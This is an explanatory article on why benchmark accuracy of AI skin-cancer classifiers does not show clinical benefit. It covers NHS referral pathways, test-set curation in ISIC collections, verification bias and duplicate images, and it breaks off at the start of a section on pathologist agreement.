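# The gap between benchmark results and clinical benefit for AI decision support in dermatology

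## How skin lesions are diagnosed and where software enters

Artificial intelligence (AI) decision support in dermatology is software that analyses an image of a skin lesion (any patch or growth that differs from the surrounding skin) and gives information or advice to a clinician, who makes the decision. Most of it concerns skin cancer, especially melanoma. Developers usually test it on stored photographs with known diagnoses, where it often matches or beats dermatologists. Far fewer studies have tested whether patients do better when their doctors use it. Image tests alone cannot show this, because reading a photograph is one step in a process that starts with a patient's concern and sometimes ends with a pathologist examining tissue under a microscope.

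Five kinds of lesion come up again and again in this research:

- Melanoma is a cancer of the skin's pigment-producing cells, rarer than the other skin cancers but likelier to spread and to kill.
- Basal cell carcinoma is the commonest skin cancer and rarely spreads.
- Squamous cell carcinoma can spread, though patients do well when doctors find it early.
- Ordinary moles, or naevi, are harmless clusters of pigment cells.
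- Seborrhoeic keratoses are harmless, often waxy or warty growths that become common with age, and dark ones can resemble melanoma.

Early diagnosis matters most for melanoma. Almost everyone diagnosed at stage 1 survives at least five years, compared with about 7 in 10 people diagnosed at stage 3, according to Cancer Research UK's *Managing suspected skin cancer in primary care*.

### From a changing mole to a pathology report

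In a hypothetical case, a 55-year-old woman in England notices that a mole on her calf has grown over the summer. Growth is a warning sign because, according to Patient.info's *Black and brown skin lesions*, ordinary moles stay the same, whereas a melanoma changes in size, shape or colour over weeks or months. A typical mole is also symmetrical, evenly brown and less than 5 mm across, but her general practitioner (GP) measures this one at 8 mm.

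The GP uses a weighted checklist, which Cancer Research UK sets out. A change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour score two points each. A diameter of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation score one each. Three or more points call for an urgent referral, and she has exactly three, two for the growth and one for the diameter. Some GPs also use dermoscopy, examining the skin through an illuminated magnifier that cuts surface glare and shows structures invisible to the naked eye. According to GPnotebook's *Skin cancer (NICE guidance for urgent referral guidance for suspected cancer)*, a dermoscopy result that suggests melanoma is enough on its own for an urgent referral.

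The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidance for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Under NICE's *Quality statement 2*, a patient should have a diagnosis, or know that she does not have cancer, within 28 days of referral. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) reports that UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year, about 60% of them urgent, and that only 6% of the urgent ones are skin cancer. Somebody still has to assess the other 94% of urgent referrals, and the NHS in England had only 659 consultant dermatologists in a 2021 count.

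To shorten the queue, many hospitals use teledermatology: a nurse or medical photographer takes pictures of the lesion, some of them through a dermoscope, and a dermatologist reads them remotely. This saves appointments at some cost in information. The dermatologist cannot feel the lesion and cannot look over the rest of the patient's skin, where a second lesion may turn up. (Clinical experts told NICE that dermatologists currently lack the time for full-body examinations anyway.)

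Suppose she sees a dermatologist in person. NICE's melanoma guideline recommends that someone trained in dermoscopy use it to examine every pigmented lesion a GP refers. If the mole is plainly harmless, she goes home with advice to return if it changes. If it looks unusual but does not need removal yet, the dermatologist photographs it and compares it with the photograph three months later. If it looks suspicious, the dermatologist cuts it out whole, with a narrow margin of normal skin. bpacnz's *Melanoma detection*, guidance for doctors in New Zealand, sets that margin at 2 mm and allows monitoring only for flat lesions of low concern. It recommends removing an undiagnosed raised lesion rather than monitoring it.

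A pathologist examines the removed tissue under a microscope, a method called histopathology. According to Patient.info's *Malignant melanoma of skin*, a melanoma diagnosis should be based on histopathology. Most research on skin cancer software also uses it as the reference standard, the method that determines which diagnosis counts as correct, although pathologists disagree about some lesions.

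Much of the later treatment depends on the pathology report. For melanoma in situ, which is confined to the top layer of the skin, NICE advises surgeons to consider taking a further margin of at least 0.5 cm. The margin is usually 1 cm for stage I and 2 cm for stage II. If the melanoma is more than 1 mm deep, doctors should also consider a biopsy of the nearest lymph nodes. If the dermatologist had discharged the woman, no pathologist would have examined the mole, and nobody would know for certain what it was.

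### What an image classifier takes in and puts out

Most skin cancer software of the past decade uses a convolutional neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples which patterns of pixels go with which diagnosis. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels. Given a new image, the network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each diagnosis on its list. Adding up the scores for the cancerous diagnoses gives a single cancer score. The developer or the clinic then sets a threshold above which a lesion counts as suspicious.

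A network that receives only one photograph lacks much of the information the GP had. The woman with the changing mole scored two of her three points for growth, which a single photograph cannot show, and the third for diameter, which nobody can measure from a photograph without a scale. Some systems also use the patient's age or the site of the lesion, but the best-known tests used images alone.

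### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose software examines 1,000 lesions from the urgent referral queue. NICE reports a prevalence of 6%, meaning that 6% of the examined lesions are cancers, so 60 are cancers and 940 are harmless. The other numbers in this table are invented, though not far from those of products in use.

| | Cancer | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the lesion | 57 | 282 | 339 |
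| Software clears the lesion | 3 | 658 | 661 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the software flags (57 of 60, or 95%). Specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it clears (658 of 940, or 70%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged lesions that are cancers (57 of 339, or 17%). So about five out of six flagged lesions are harmless, even though the software finds nearly every cancer.

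Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 71.5% for the software in the table. It is a poor guide when cancer is rare, since a program that called every lesion benign would score 94%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging sensitivity and specificity. On that measure, the software scores 82.5% and the program that calls every lesion benign scores 50%.

The same caution applies to figures about ruling cancer out. In the table, 658 of the 661 lesions the software cleared are harmless, which is 99.5%. That figure is high partly because 94% of all the lesions in the table are harmless. With the same specificity, software that missed one cancer in five would still reach 98.2%.

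All of these figures apply to one threshold. With a lower one, the software might flag 59 of the 60 cancers but clear only 470 of the harmless lesions, so sensitivity would rise to 98% and specificity fall to 50%. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on any threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random cancer above a random harmless lesion. The 60 cancers and 940 harmless lesions make 56,400 possible pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 means the cancer scores higher in 50,760 of them. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but a clinic has to pick a threshold and accept the errors it produces.

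### Where the software can come in

Software can first enter diagnosis in the patient's home, before any doctor is involved. SkinVision is an app for lay users that carries the European CE mark for medical devices. In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, Jahn, Navarini and colleagues (2022) tested it on 1,204 pigmented lesions and found that it flagged too many as suspicious. At home, no trained person checks the app's warning before the user sees it.

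In primary care, the decision is whether to refer the patient. Dermalyser, the subject of *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system*, takes a dermoscopic photograph from the GP and returns either "Melanoma cannot be excluded" or "No signs of Melanoma". An early prototype had 90% sensitivity and 65% specificity in synthetic tests, which involved no patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised DermaSensor, an American device that does not use photographs, to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whom to refer, according to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation* (2024). It is for patients aged 40 and over whose lesion a doctor already finds suspicious, not for screening. FDA's *Product Classification* likewise describes software aids for doctors without training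 in skin cancer diagnosis as a second read, used once the doctor already finds a lesion suspicious.

The NHS now uses software on a large scale for referral triage, between the GP and the dermatologist. The software is DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics. Hospital staff photograph the lesion through a dermoscopic lens on a smartphone, and DERM assigns it to one of seven classes: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, two kinds of early or pre-cancerous growth, atypical mole, or benign. If a lesion has features of more than one class, DERM reports the most serious. A dermatologist reviews the cases that DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer. A benign result can take the patient off the urgent pathway without any doctor looking at the images.

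About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible for DERM in the company's NHS data. Studies excluded lesions for reasons that included being covered by hair or being on the palms, soles or nails. In May 2025, NICE allowed DERM's use for three years only, while the company gathers more evidence, and asked that a professional review results for people with black or brown skin. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left those recommendations unchanged.

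Even so, the use of DERM is growing quickly. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it goes live in all 18 NHS trusts (hospital organisations) in South East England from autumn 2026, which extends it to another 9 million people. The article also reports that DERM was 99.5% successful at ruling out skin cancer, according to Skin Analytics' own monitoring data. This figure appears to be calculated from the cleared lesions, like the one above, and if so it needs the same caution. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced that a version called DERM Zero had been certified for use on a standard smartphone.

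The last point where software enters is the specialist clinic, where the dermatologist has examined the lesion and is deciding whether to biopsy it. Moleanalyzer pro provides additional information on pigmented lesions to inform that decision. NICE left it out of its 2025 assessment because it is not a triage tool. NICE's melanoma guideline still contains a 2015 recommendation against routine use of computer-assisted diagnosis for pigmented lesions, so English guidance is currently more open to software for triaging referrals than in the specialist clinic. In the United States, FDA (2026) eased the regulation of optical devices for melanoma detection that aid physicians trained in skin cancer diagnosis, moving them from its strictest class to the middle one in a final order of March 2026.

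A mistake has different consequences at each of these points, so a sensitivity of 95% may be acceptable at one and worryingly low at another. If an app misses a melanoma, the patient may never see a doctor. If automated triage misses it, she may lose her place in the urgent queue. In the specialist clinic, a trained person has looked at the lesion and can overrule the software.

### How the claim of dermatologist-level performance arose

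Researchers had been trying to automate the diagnosis of skin lesions for more than 30 years, with limited accuracy, according to *What is AI?*, a review for dermatologists. The turning point was *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, published in *Nature* by Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues in 2017. They took a Google network that had learned to sort everyday photographs and retrained it on 129,450 skin images covering 2,032 diseases. They then compared it with dermatologists on images with biopsy-proven diagnoses in three tasks: telling carcinomas from seborrhoeic keratoses, melanomas from moles in ordinary photographs, and melanomas from moles in dermoscopic images.

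Between 21 and 25 dermatologists took part in each task. For each image, they chose whether to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient. Each dermatologist's choices gave one sensitivity and one specificity, which can be plotted as a single point. The network's results formed a curve, with a point for every possible threshold, and most of the dermatologists' points fell below it. The network's AUC was above 0.91 in all three tasks. The results were similar when Esteva and colleagues asked the dermatologists only whether the lesion was malignant, which suggests that caution in choosing an action does not explain the difference.

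However, the tasks were narrower than a dermatologist's work. In each task, a lesion could belong to only one of two groups, whereas the woman's changing mole might belong to neither. Cancers were also far more common than in a clinic. The carcinoma task had 65 among 135 images (48%), about eight times the share among urgent referrals in the UK. On those images, the software in the table above, with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, would have a positive predictive value of about 75% instead of 17%.

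When Esteva and colleagues widened the task to three groups (benign, malignant and non-neoplastic, meaning not a growth), the network scored 72.1% and two dermatologists scored about 66%. They called this measure overall accuracy, but it is the average of the accuracies for each group, which makes it a form of balanced accuracy. They considered the result inconclusive because dermatologists had supplied many of the labels without a biopsy, and they called for further research in real clinics. Other researchers could not check the work directly because the team released neither training nor test data and did not run the network on a public benchmark, as *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* points out.

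A much larger and more open contest followed in 2019. In *Comparison of the accuracy of human readers versus machine-learning algorithms*, Tschandl, Codella and colleagues compared 511 readers from 63 countries, just over half of them board-certified dermatologists, with 139 algorithms from 77 laboratories. The laboratories received 10,015 training images. The test set held 1,511 dermoscopic images, which the readers diagnosed in random batches of 30, choosing among seven categories that covered the common benign and malignant pigmented lesions.

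The readers averaged 17.91 correct answers out of 30, and the algorithms averaged 19.92. The gap was much wider between 27 experts with more than ten years of experience, who averaged 18.78, and the three best algorithms, which averaged 25.43. Picking the best three of 139 entries favours the software somewhat, because luck tends to contribute to top scores, but it is unlikely to explain a lead of more than six answers in 30.

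Two details qualify the result. LISAvienna noted that the readers were not told the patient's age, which a doctor in a clinic would know. The experts also trailed the three best algorithms by 11.4% on images from the same sources as the training set, but by only 3.6% on images from other sources. Tschandl and colleagues concluded that such software should have a larger role in practice, but they named its weakness on images from new sources as a problem for future research.

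Haggenmüller, Maron and colleagues reviewed 19 studies comparing software with clinicians. The software did at least as well in all of them, but almost all took place in "highly artificial settings" with single images of the suspicious lesion. Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, pooled 19 studies of dermoscopic images. The software performed slightly better than expert dermatologists, with 86.3% sensitivity and 78.4% specificity against their 84.2% and 74.4%. Compared with generalists, it detected many more of the cancers (92.5% sensitivity against 64.6%) but also produced more false positives (66.5% specificity against 72.8%).

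Foundation models are a newer type of software, trained on a very large and varied collection of data and then adapted to particular tasks. In *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, LaGrego (2026) described a study by Anriot and colleagues in which one such model did better than less experienced clinicians but did not match the experts.

### Four claims

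"Dermatologist-level" is a statement about images in a test. The case for using the software on patients needs more than that. It consists of four claims, and each can fail even where the one before it holds:

1. The model is accurate on stored images. It gives cancers higher scores than harmless lesions in a collection whose answers are known.
2. It is accurate in the clinic. It also scores the mole on the woman's calf correctly, from a photograph that a nurse took that morning.
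3. It changes decisions for the better. If the dermatologist was going to remove the mole anyway, a correct warning makes no difference. The software has to lead doctors to remove cancers that they would have left, or to leave harmless lesions that they would have removed.
4. Patients fare better. The woman lives longer, or has less surgery, or waits less time for an answer, than she would have without the software.

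## How public test sets are assembled and which lesions they leave out

The first claim, that a model is accurate on stored images, depends on which images were stored. Many published tests use the same few public collections. Most of these collections are in the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a partnership of universities and companies that has also run public competitions for skin image software since 2016.

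The best known is HAM10000 ("Human Against Machine with 10000 training images"). Its images come from 20 years of records at a university hospital in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018, *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*). Laboratories trained their software on it for ISIC's 2018 competition, and algorithms from that competition were later tested against 511 human readers. The images for the 2020 competition, which ISIC held with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), came from specialist centres in New York, Barcelona, Vienna, Brisbane and Sydney (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2021, *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*).

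To build SLICE-3D, the largest of the collections, Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024, *The SLICE-3D dataset*) instead used software to crop individual lesions from whole-body photographs taken at seven centres on three continents. Ricci Lara, Rodríguez Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023, *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina*) describe how they chose cases for a much smaller collection from a single hospital in Buenos Aires.

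| Collection | Images | Images showing cancer | Images with a biopsy result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 10,015 | 16% | 53% |
| SIIM-ISIC 2020 (training set) | 33,126 | 1.8% (melanoma only) | 6% |
| SLICE-3D | 401,059 | 0.1% | about 0.3% |
| Buenos Aires | 1,616 | 46% | 64% |

The HAM10000 figure covers only melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. It would be 20% if it included the 327 images of actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, which some classify as very early squamous cell carcinoma and others as precursors of it.

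None of these shares is close to the 6% found among urgent referrals in England. Organisers often add cancers on purpose, and ISIC states that its 2018 images over-represent them. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection* (Codella, Gutman and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2017 competition, in which 117 of the 600 test images showed melanomas. Organisers have good reason to add cancers, because at the 2020 set's rate of 1.8%, 600 images would include about 11 melanomas, far too few to measure sensitivity. But a positive predictive value calculated on such a set, as on Esteva's images, means little in a clinic.

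### From the skin to the archive

A mole on a woman's calf might end up in a test set built from clinic photographs, but only if she notices it, her GP refers her and a dermatologist decides to photograph it. If all three mistake a melanoma for an age spot, there will be no dermoscopic image of it. Decision support would be most useful for these melanomas, but testing on clinic photographs cannot show whether the software would catch them.

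The clinics also see many patients at high risk of melanoma. The Vienna hospital follows people with many moles and a personal or family history of melanoma, and the New York centre also runs a high-risk clinic. In the 2020 set, 21% of the 2,056 patients had at least one melanoma. However, one of the Queensland studies behind that set recruited people from the electoral roll and photographed every mole over 5 mm, and the Vienna dermatologists monitor a few randomly chosen, unremarkable moles along with the odd-looking ones. Ordinary harmless lesions are still scarce in dermoscopic collections, and Kurtansky and colleagues warn that nobody knows how software behaves when it is trained on too few of them.

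SLICE-3D avoids most of the bias that arises when doctors choose which lesions to photograph. A patient stands in a frame with 92 cameras, and software finds the lesions and crops a 15 mm square around each one larger than 2.5 mm, whether or not a doctor thought it interesting. The patients were still selected, because all 1,042 came from high-risk practices, which gave priority to people with an earlier biopsy or skin cancer. The crops average only 133 pixels across, roughly the detail of a cropped smartphone photograph, so they cannot replace dermoscopic images.

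In the other collections, specialists took most of the photographs with good equipment. Cliff Rosendahl, who runs the Queensland practice, took all of its HAM10000 images. The oldest Vienna images are slides that the department made partly for teaching. The HAM10000 team corrected images by hand when they were too dark or had a yellow or green tint.

Next come the quality checks. The Queensland practice had 36,802 images with a matching pathology report, and 2,259 of them are in HAM10000. That drop looks alarming, but many of the other images were overviews or close-ups taken without a dermatoscope. The reasons for excluding a lesion matter more. Tschandl and colleagues removed:

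- lesions with no pigment at all, including melanomas that lack the dark colour people look for
- lesions under the nails, in the eye or on mucous membranes
- images that were out of focus or obscured by gel bubbles
- diagnoses outside seven categories, which together covered more than 95% of the pigmented lesions at the two sites
- lesions with an ambiguous pathology report, such as one that favoured a mole but could not rule out an early melanoma.

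The 2020 set contains only melanomas and harmless lesions that can resemble them, so it has no basal cell or squamous cell carcinomas. Rotemberg and colleagues also showed experts screens of 30 images with the same diagnosis and asked them to flag any that seemed mislabelled. The experts spent about four seconds on a screen when they flagged one image, and the team removed 2.7% of the reviewed images. Many of those images were probably mislabelled, but a melanoma that looks like a mole would also stand out among typical melanomas, so the check may have removed some difficult lesions too.

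Each of these exclusions is reasonable if the aim is a test with clear answers. But a clinic cannot exclude anybody, and the lesions that curators tend to remove are often hard for doctors too. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* studied dermoscopic images that both neural networks and dermatologists had misclassified. It measured agreement among dermatologists with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.456 on a control set and 0.275 on the difficult images. If curators accept an unbiopsied lesion only when experts agree about it, they will include few such images.

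### How an unbiopsied lesion gets its label

Every cancer in the four collections has a pathology report, but most of the harmless lesions do not, because doctors rarely cut out a mole that looks harmless. The curators needed another basis for labeling those lesions benign.

For HAM10000, Tschandl and colleagues accepted three kinds of evidence that a lesion was benign without a biopsy. A mole counted as benign if one very experienced dermatologist judged that it had not changed over three follow-up visits or a year and a half. Some growths on the face counted as benign after confocal microscopy, which images living skin in nearly enough detail to show single cells. Typical harmless lesions with neither kind of evidence were included only if two of the researchers, looking at the image independently, gave the same unequivocal benign diagnosis. The paper notes that doctors had usually photographed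 these lesions for teaching.

Overall, 53% of the images have a biopsy result, but the share varies widely by source. All the Queensland images have one, compared with only 1.2% of the 3,954 images from the Vienna mole-monitoring system. That system supplied 55% of the moles in HAM10000 but only 2% of the melanomas. A model could therefore gain some of its score by recognising how that system's images look instead of recognising the disease.

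In the 2020 set, 94% of the images show lesions that nobody biopsied. Rotemberg and colleagues counted a lesion as benign if it showed no malignant change over at least six months of monitoring, or if experts agreed that it was harmless. A slow-growing melanoma may show no malignant change in six months. SLICE-3D has the weakest rule, which counts a lesion as benign if a dermatologist saw it during a full skin examination, was not concerned and did not biopsy it.

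The dermatologists will have been right about nearly all of the unbiopsied lesions, since the vast majority of skin lesions are harmless. But SLICE-3D contains about 400,000 unbiopsied lesions and only 393 confirmed cancers, so even a tiny error rate would matter. If one in a thousand of the unbiopsied lesions were an overlooked cancer, the overlooked cancers would outnumber the confirmed ones. The true rate is unknown and may well be far lower. A model that flags an overlooked cancer is scored as having made a false positive.

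Labels of this kind also make a test partly circular. If a lesion is labelled benign because dermatologists thought it was, a model gets credit for agreeing with them even when they are wrong. *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets* (Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Hekler and colleagues in which a network trained on dermatologists' majority opinions scored 75% against labels from dermatologists and 64% against biopsy results. The experiment used only 804 images. All were of lesions that doctors had biopsied, which were therefore harder than average, so the gap would probably be smaller in a more ordinary mixture.

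### Verification bias

Testing software only on lesions with a biopsy result causes verification bias, because doctors do not choose lesions for biopsy at random.

In an invented example, a clinic sees 2,000 lesions, of which 100 are melanomas. A model flags 80 of the melanomas and 190 of the 1,900 harmless lesions, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Doctors then biopsy 90% of the flagged lesions and 10% of the others.

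| | Melanomas | Melanomas biopsied | Harmless lesions | Harmless lesions biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 72 | 190 | 171 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 2 | 1,710 | 171 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 1,900 | 342 |

A researcher who has only the biopsied lesions will calculate a sensitivity of 97% (the model flagged 72 of 74 melanomas) and a specificity of 50% (it cleared 171 of 342 harmless lesions). The sensitivity is too high because 18 of the 20 melanomas the model missed were never biopsied, and the specificity is too low because doctors did not biopsy most of the harmless lesions it cleared.

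In most public collections, the doctors who ordered the biopsies had no software to consult. The bias still arises if the model flags the same lesions that doctors find suspicious, which will often happen because both respond to irregular shapes and colours.

The standard remedy is the Begg-Greenes correction, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983. It uses the biopsied lesions to estimate how many melanomas there are among all the lesions:

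1. Of the 243 flagged lesions that doctors biopsied, 72 were melanomas (29.6%). Applied to all 270 flagged lesions, that share gives 80 melanomas.
2. Of the 173 unflagged lesions that doctors biopsied, 2 were melanomas (1.2%). Applied to all 1,730 unflagged lesions, that share gives 20 melanomas.
3. The corrected sensitivity is 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80%. The other 190 flagged and 1,710 unflagged lesions must be harmless, so the corrected specificity is 1,710 ÷ (1,710 + 190), or 90%.

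In general, let F and U be the numbers of flagged and unflagged lesions, and let f and u be the shares of melanomas among the biopsied lesions in each group. Then:

- Corrected sensitivity = Ff ÷ (Ff + Uu)
- Corrected specificity = U(1 − u) ÷ [U(1 − u) + F(1 − f)]

The correction assumes that, among lesions with the same model result, melanomas and harmless lesions are equally likely to be biopsied. It gives the right answer here because the example meets that assumption.

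That would be true only if dermatologists were poor at choosing which lesions to biopsy. If they still biopsy 173 of the unflagged lesions but choose well enough to find 10 of the 20 melanomas there instead of 2, the correction estimates 100 melanomas among the unflagged lesions and a sensitivity of 44%. The uncorrected figure would be 88%, which is closer to the true 80%. Researchers can reduce this error by applying the correction separately to lesions that doctors found more and less suspicious, if those judgments were recorded. The correction is also imprecise when biopsies find few melanomas. In the original example, the estimate for all 1,730 unflagged lesions rests on two melanomas, and if the biopsies had found four, the corrected sensitivity would have been 67%.

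The correction cannot be made with a collection that contains only biopsied lesions, because it requires the model's results on the lesions that nobody biopsied. Collections such as SLICE-3D include those lesions but label them benign. In the invented example, including them would fix the specificity, at just under 90%, but the sensitivity would still be 97% because the unbiopsied melanomas would be labelled benign. The large modern collections therefore probably measure false alarms more accurately than missed cancers.

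Test sets made up only of biopsied lesions are difficult in one way, because every benign lesion in them looked suspicious enough for someone to biopsy. In October 2026, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested three models on 200 such lesions from MILK10k, a public ISIC collection. Half were cancers or actinic keratoses. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each chose the correct diagnosis from six options for 42% of the lesions. A network of a type that Google published in 2015, which Lynch had retrained on public skin images, was correct for 62%. All three might score higher on the unremarkable moles common in most clinics, and their ranking could change.

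### Duplicate images and repeated use

A test is fair only if the model has not already seen the lesions in it. With skin images, the same lesion often ends up in both the training and test sets by accident, because a collection can include several images of it. The 10,015 images in HAM10000 show 7,470 lesions, some of them photographed at several angles or magnifications. The curators recorded which images show the same lesion, but some people who reuse the collection overlook this record.

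DermaMNIST is a version of HAM10000 that other researchers shrank to 28 by 28 pixels for quick experiments. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found that 641 lesions had images in both DermaMNIST's training and test sets, so a model can get those lesions right by remembering them. The overlap came almost entirely from how DermaMNIST's creators split the images. HAM10000's own records were nearly accurate. Among the 1,000 most similar pairs of images, they found only 18 that showed one lesion under two different lesion numbers.

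Overlap between collections is a larger problem, because researchers often combine them. The 2016 competition had 900 training images (Gutman, Codella and colleagues, 2016, *Skin Lesion Analysis toward Melanoma Detection*). Abhishek's team found 706 images that appeared in the training data for the lesion-outlining tasks of 2016, 2017 and 2018 alike. Cassidy and colleagues later removed 14,310 duplicates when they merged the training sets from 2016 to 2020, and found images used for training in one set and for testing in another. They also surveyed 35 prominent papers that used ISIC images. Twenty-two combined several datasets, but only five of the 35 mentioned removing duplicates.

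A clerical error introduced 425 exact duplicates into the 2020 set. The organisers left them in so that the public version would match the one used in the competition, and they published a list of the duplicates. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* describes near-duplicates, irrelevant pictures and wrong labels in six smaller datasets that ISIC promotes for testing.

Even a clean test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Researchers try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, and other teams then build on what was published. Some of each improvement is luck with those particular images. The 2017 test set has only 117 melanomas, so a model with a true sensitivity of 80% could easily score anywhere from 73% to 87% on it. If dozens of teams compete on the same images for years, the best published score will overstate what the best model can do.

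ISIC has partly guarded against this. For the 2020 competition, ISIC (2020) published the 10,982 test images without their diagnoses, so nobody can train on the answers, although a team can still adjust its model after seeing its score. The older sets remain in use without that protection. *CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets*, a 2026 paper, pooled all 2,750 images from the 2017 competition and made a new split, image by image. It warns that pictures of one patient may have ended up in both the training and test sets and inflated the accuracy. *Slice-based YOLO-SAM hybrid prompting framework for automatic medical image segmentation*, also from 2026, used its own split of the 2018 images for outlining lesions, and cautions that its results are not comparable with those on the official test set. Two papers that report results "on ISIC 2018" may therefore have tested their software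 on different images.

### A test with the difficult cases left in

If the curation of test sets favours software, its lead over doctors should shrink when the difficult lesions that were left out are included. Anriot, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*. Luc Thomas, who helped lead the study, told HMP Global Learning Network in *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that earlier comparisons had seemed "kind of unfair to human beings" because they did not resemble a consultation.

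The team used 1,117 cases from a platform that Thomas and his colleagues had built years earlier to test doctors and students in dermoscopy. According to LaGrego, each case had at least one ordinary photograph, at least one dermoscopic image, the patient's basic details and the lesion's history. The researchers deliberately included uncommon and difficult lesions, including rare cancers such as Merkel cell tumours, and kept images of the uneven quality that clinics produce. Between March 2023 and August 2025, 652 physicians took the test 1,092 times. They diagnosed 100 cases each time, choosing among nine categories.

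The software consisted of an older convolutional neural network and two versions of PanDerm, a foundation model. One version used only dermoscopic images, and the other also used ordinary photographs and patient information.

| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Older network | 56.7% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm, all information | 66.3% |
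| PanDerm, dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| Experts with more than 10 years of experience | 74.2% |

The older network did worse than even the least experienced physicians. The better version of PanDerm beat physicians with less than three years of experience, matched those with three to ten years, and scored two points below the experts. In the 2019 contest, by contrast, the three best algorithms averaged 85% and the experts 63%.

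Case selection probably explains part of that reversal, but the study cannot show how much, because its cases were more varied than those in the 2019 study and its readers also knew more about each patient. PanDerm gained nothing from the extra information. In McNulty (2026), *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, the researchers suggest that the ordinary photographs in the test differed too much from those used in training.

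The ranking also depends on the measure. When classifying lesions only as benign or malignant, the dermoscopy-only version of PanDerm had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians. It correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions, compared with 65% for the physicians, but the most experienced physicians had the highest sensitivity.

PanDerm's balanced accuracy and specificity imply a sensitivity of about 70%, so it missed roughly three in ten cancers at the threshold used, which would be far too many for triage. Its AUC of 0.91 suggests that a lower threshold would catch more. The same calculation gives a sensitivity of about 65% for the physicians as a group, which is odd because McNulty describes them as accepting false alarms to miss fewer cancers. Perhaps the average conceals a wide gap between beginners and experts.

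Entries to ISIC's 2018 competition had already ranked differently depending on the measure used. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019) reports that the winner had the highest balanced accuracy across the seven diagnoses, at 88.5%. The fourth-placed entry had higher plain accuracy (89.6% against 85.1%) and was slightly better at ranking melanomas above other lesions.

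The new test also has gaps. Most of the physicians were French, and half were 33 or younger. The patients were largely of European origin, and few had dark skin. The cancers that both versions of PanDerm missed seemed to be disproportionately on the hands and feet, and the researchers suspect that public training images include too few melanomas from those sites. The 2020 ISIC set fits that explanation. Of its 33,126 images, 375 show the palms or soles, and five of those are melanomas.

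## How reliable histopathology is as the reference standard

In the public collections, the cancers are the lesions that pathologists called cancer, so a sensitivity of 90% means that the software flagged 90% of those lesions. The figure would change if other pathologists called different lesions cancer.

### What a pathologist sees that a camera cannot

Suppose the dermatologist cuts out the mole on the woman's calf, preserves it in formalin and sends it to a laboratory. Technicians slice it, embed the slices in paraffin wax and shave off sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. They stain the sections with haematoxylin and eosin, dyes that colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. A pathologist examines the sections under a microscope and writes a report, usually knowing the patient's age, the site of the lesion and what the dermatologist suspected.

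An 8 mm mole could yield more than a thousand sections, but the pathologist normally looks at only a handful. If those leave doubt, the laboratory can cut deeper into the wax block or apply immunostains, which mark particular proteins. This sometimes changes the result. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, Ronchi, Pagliuca and colleagues (2021) describe a woman with a melanoma 1.3 mm thick. They had to examine several levels of the tissue to show that it had a microscopic ulcer, which raised the cancer's stage.

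A photograph shows a lesion from above, whereas a section shows it from the side, cell by cell. The pathologist can see whether a melanoma is still in situ or has invaded the layer below, look for dividing cells, and measure how deep the tumour goes (the Breslow thickness). Researchers have good reason to use histopathology as the reference standard, because it draws on information that the image lacks and because doctors base treatment on it.

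### Eight pathologists and 792 lesions

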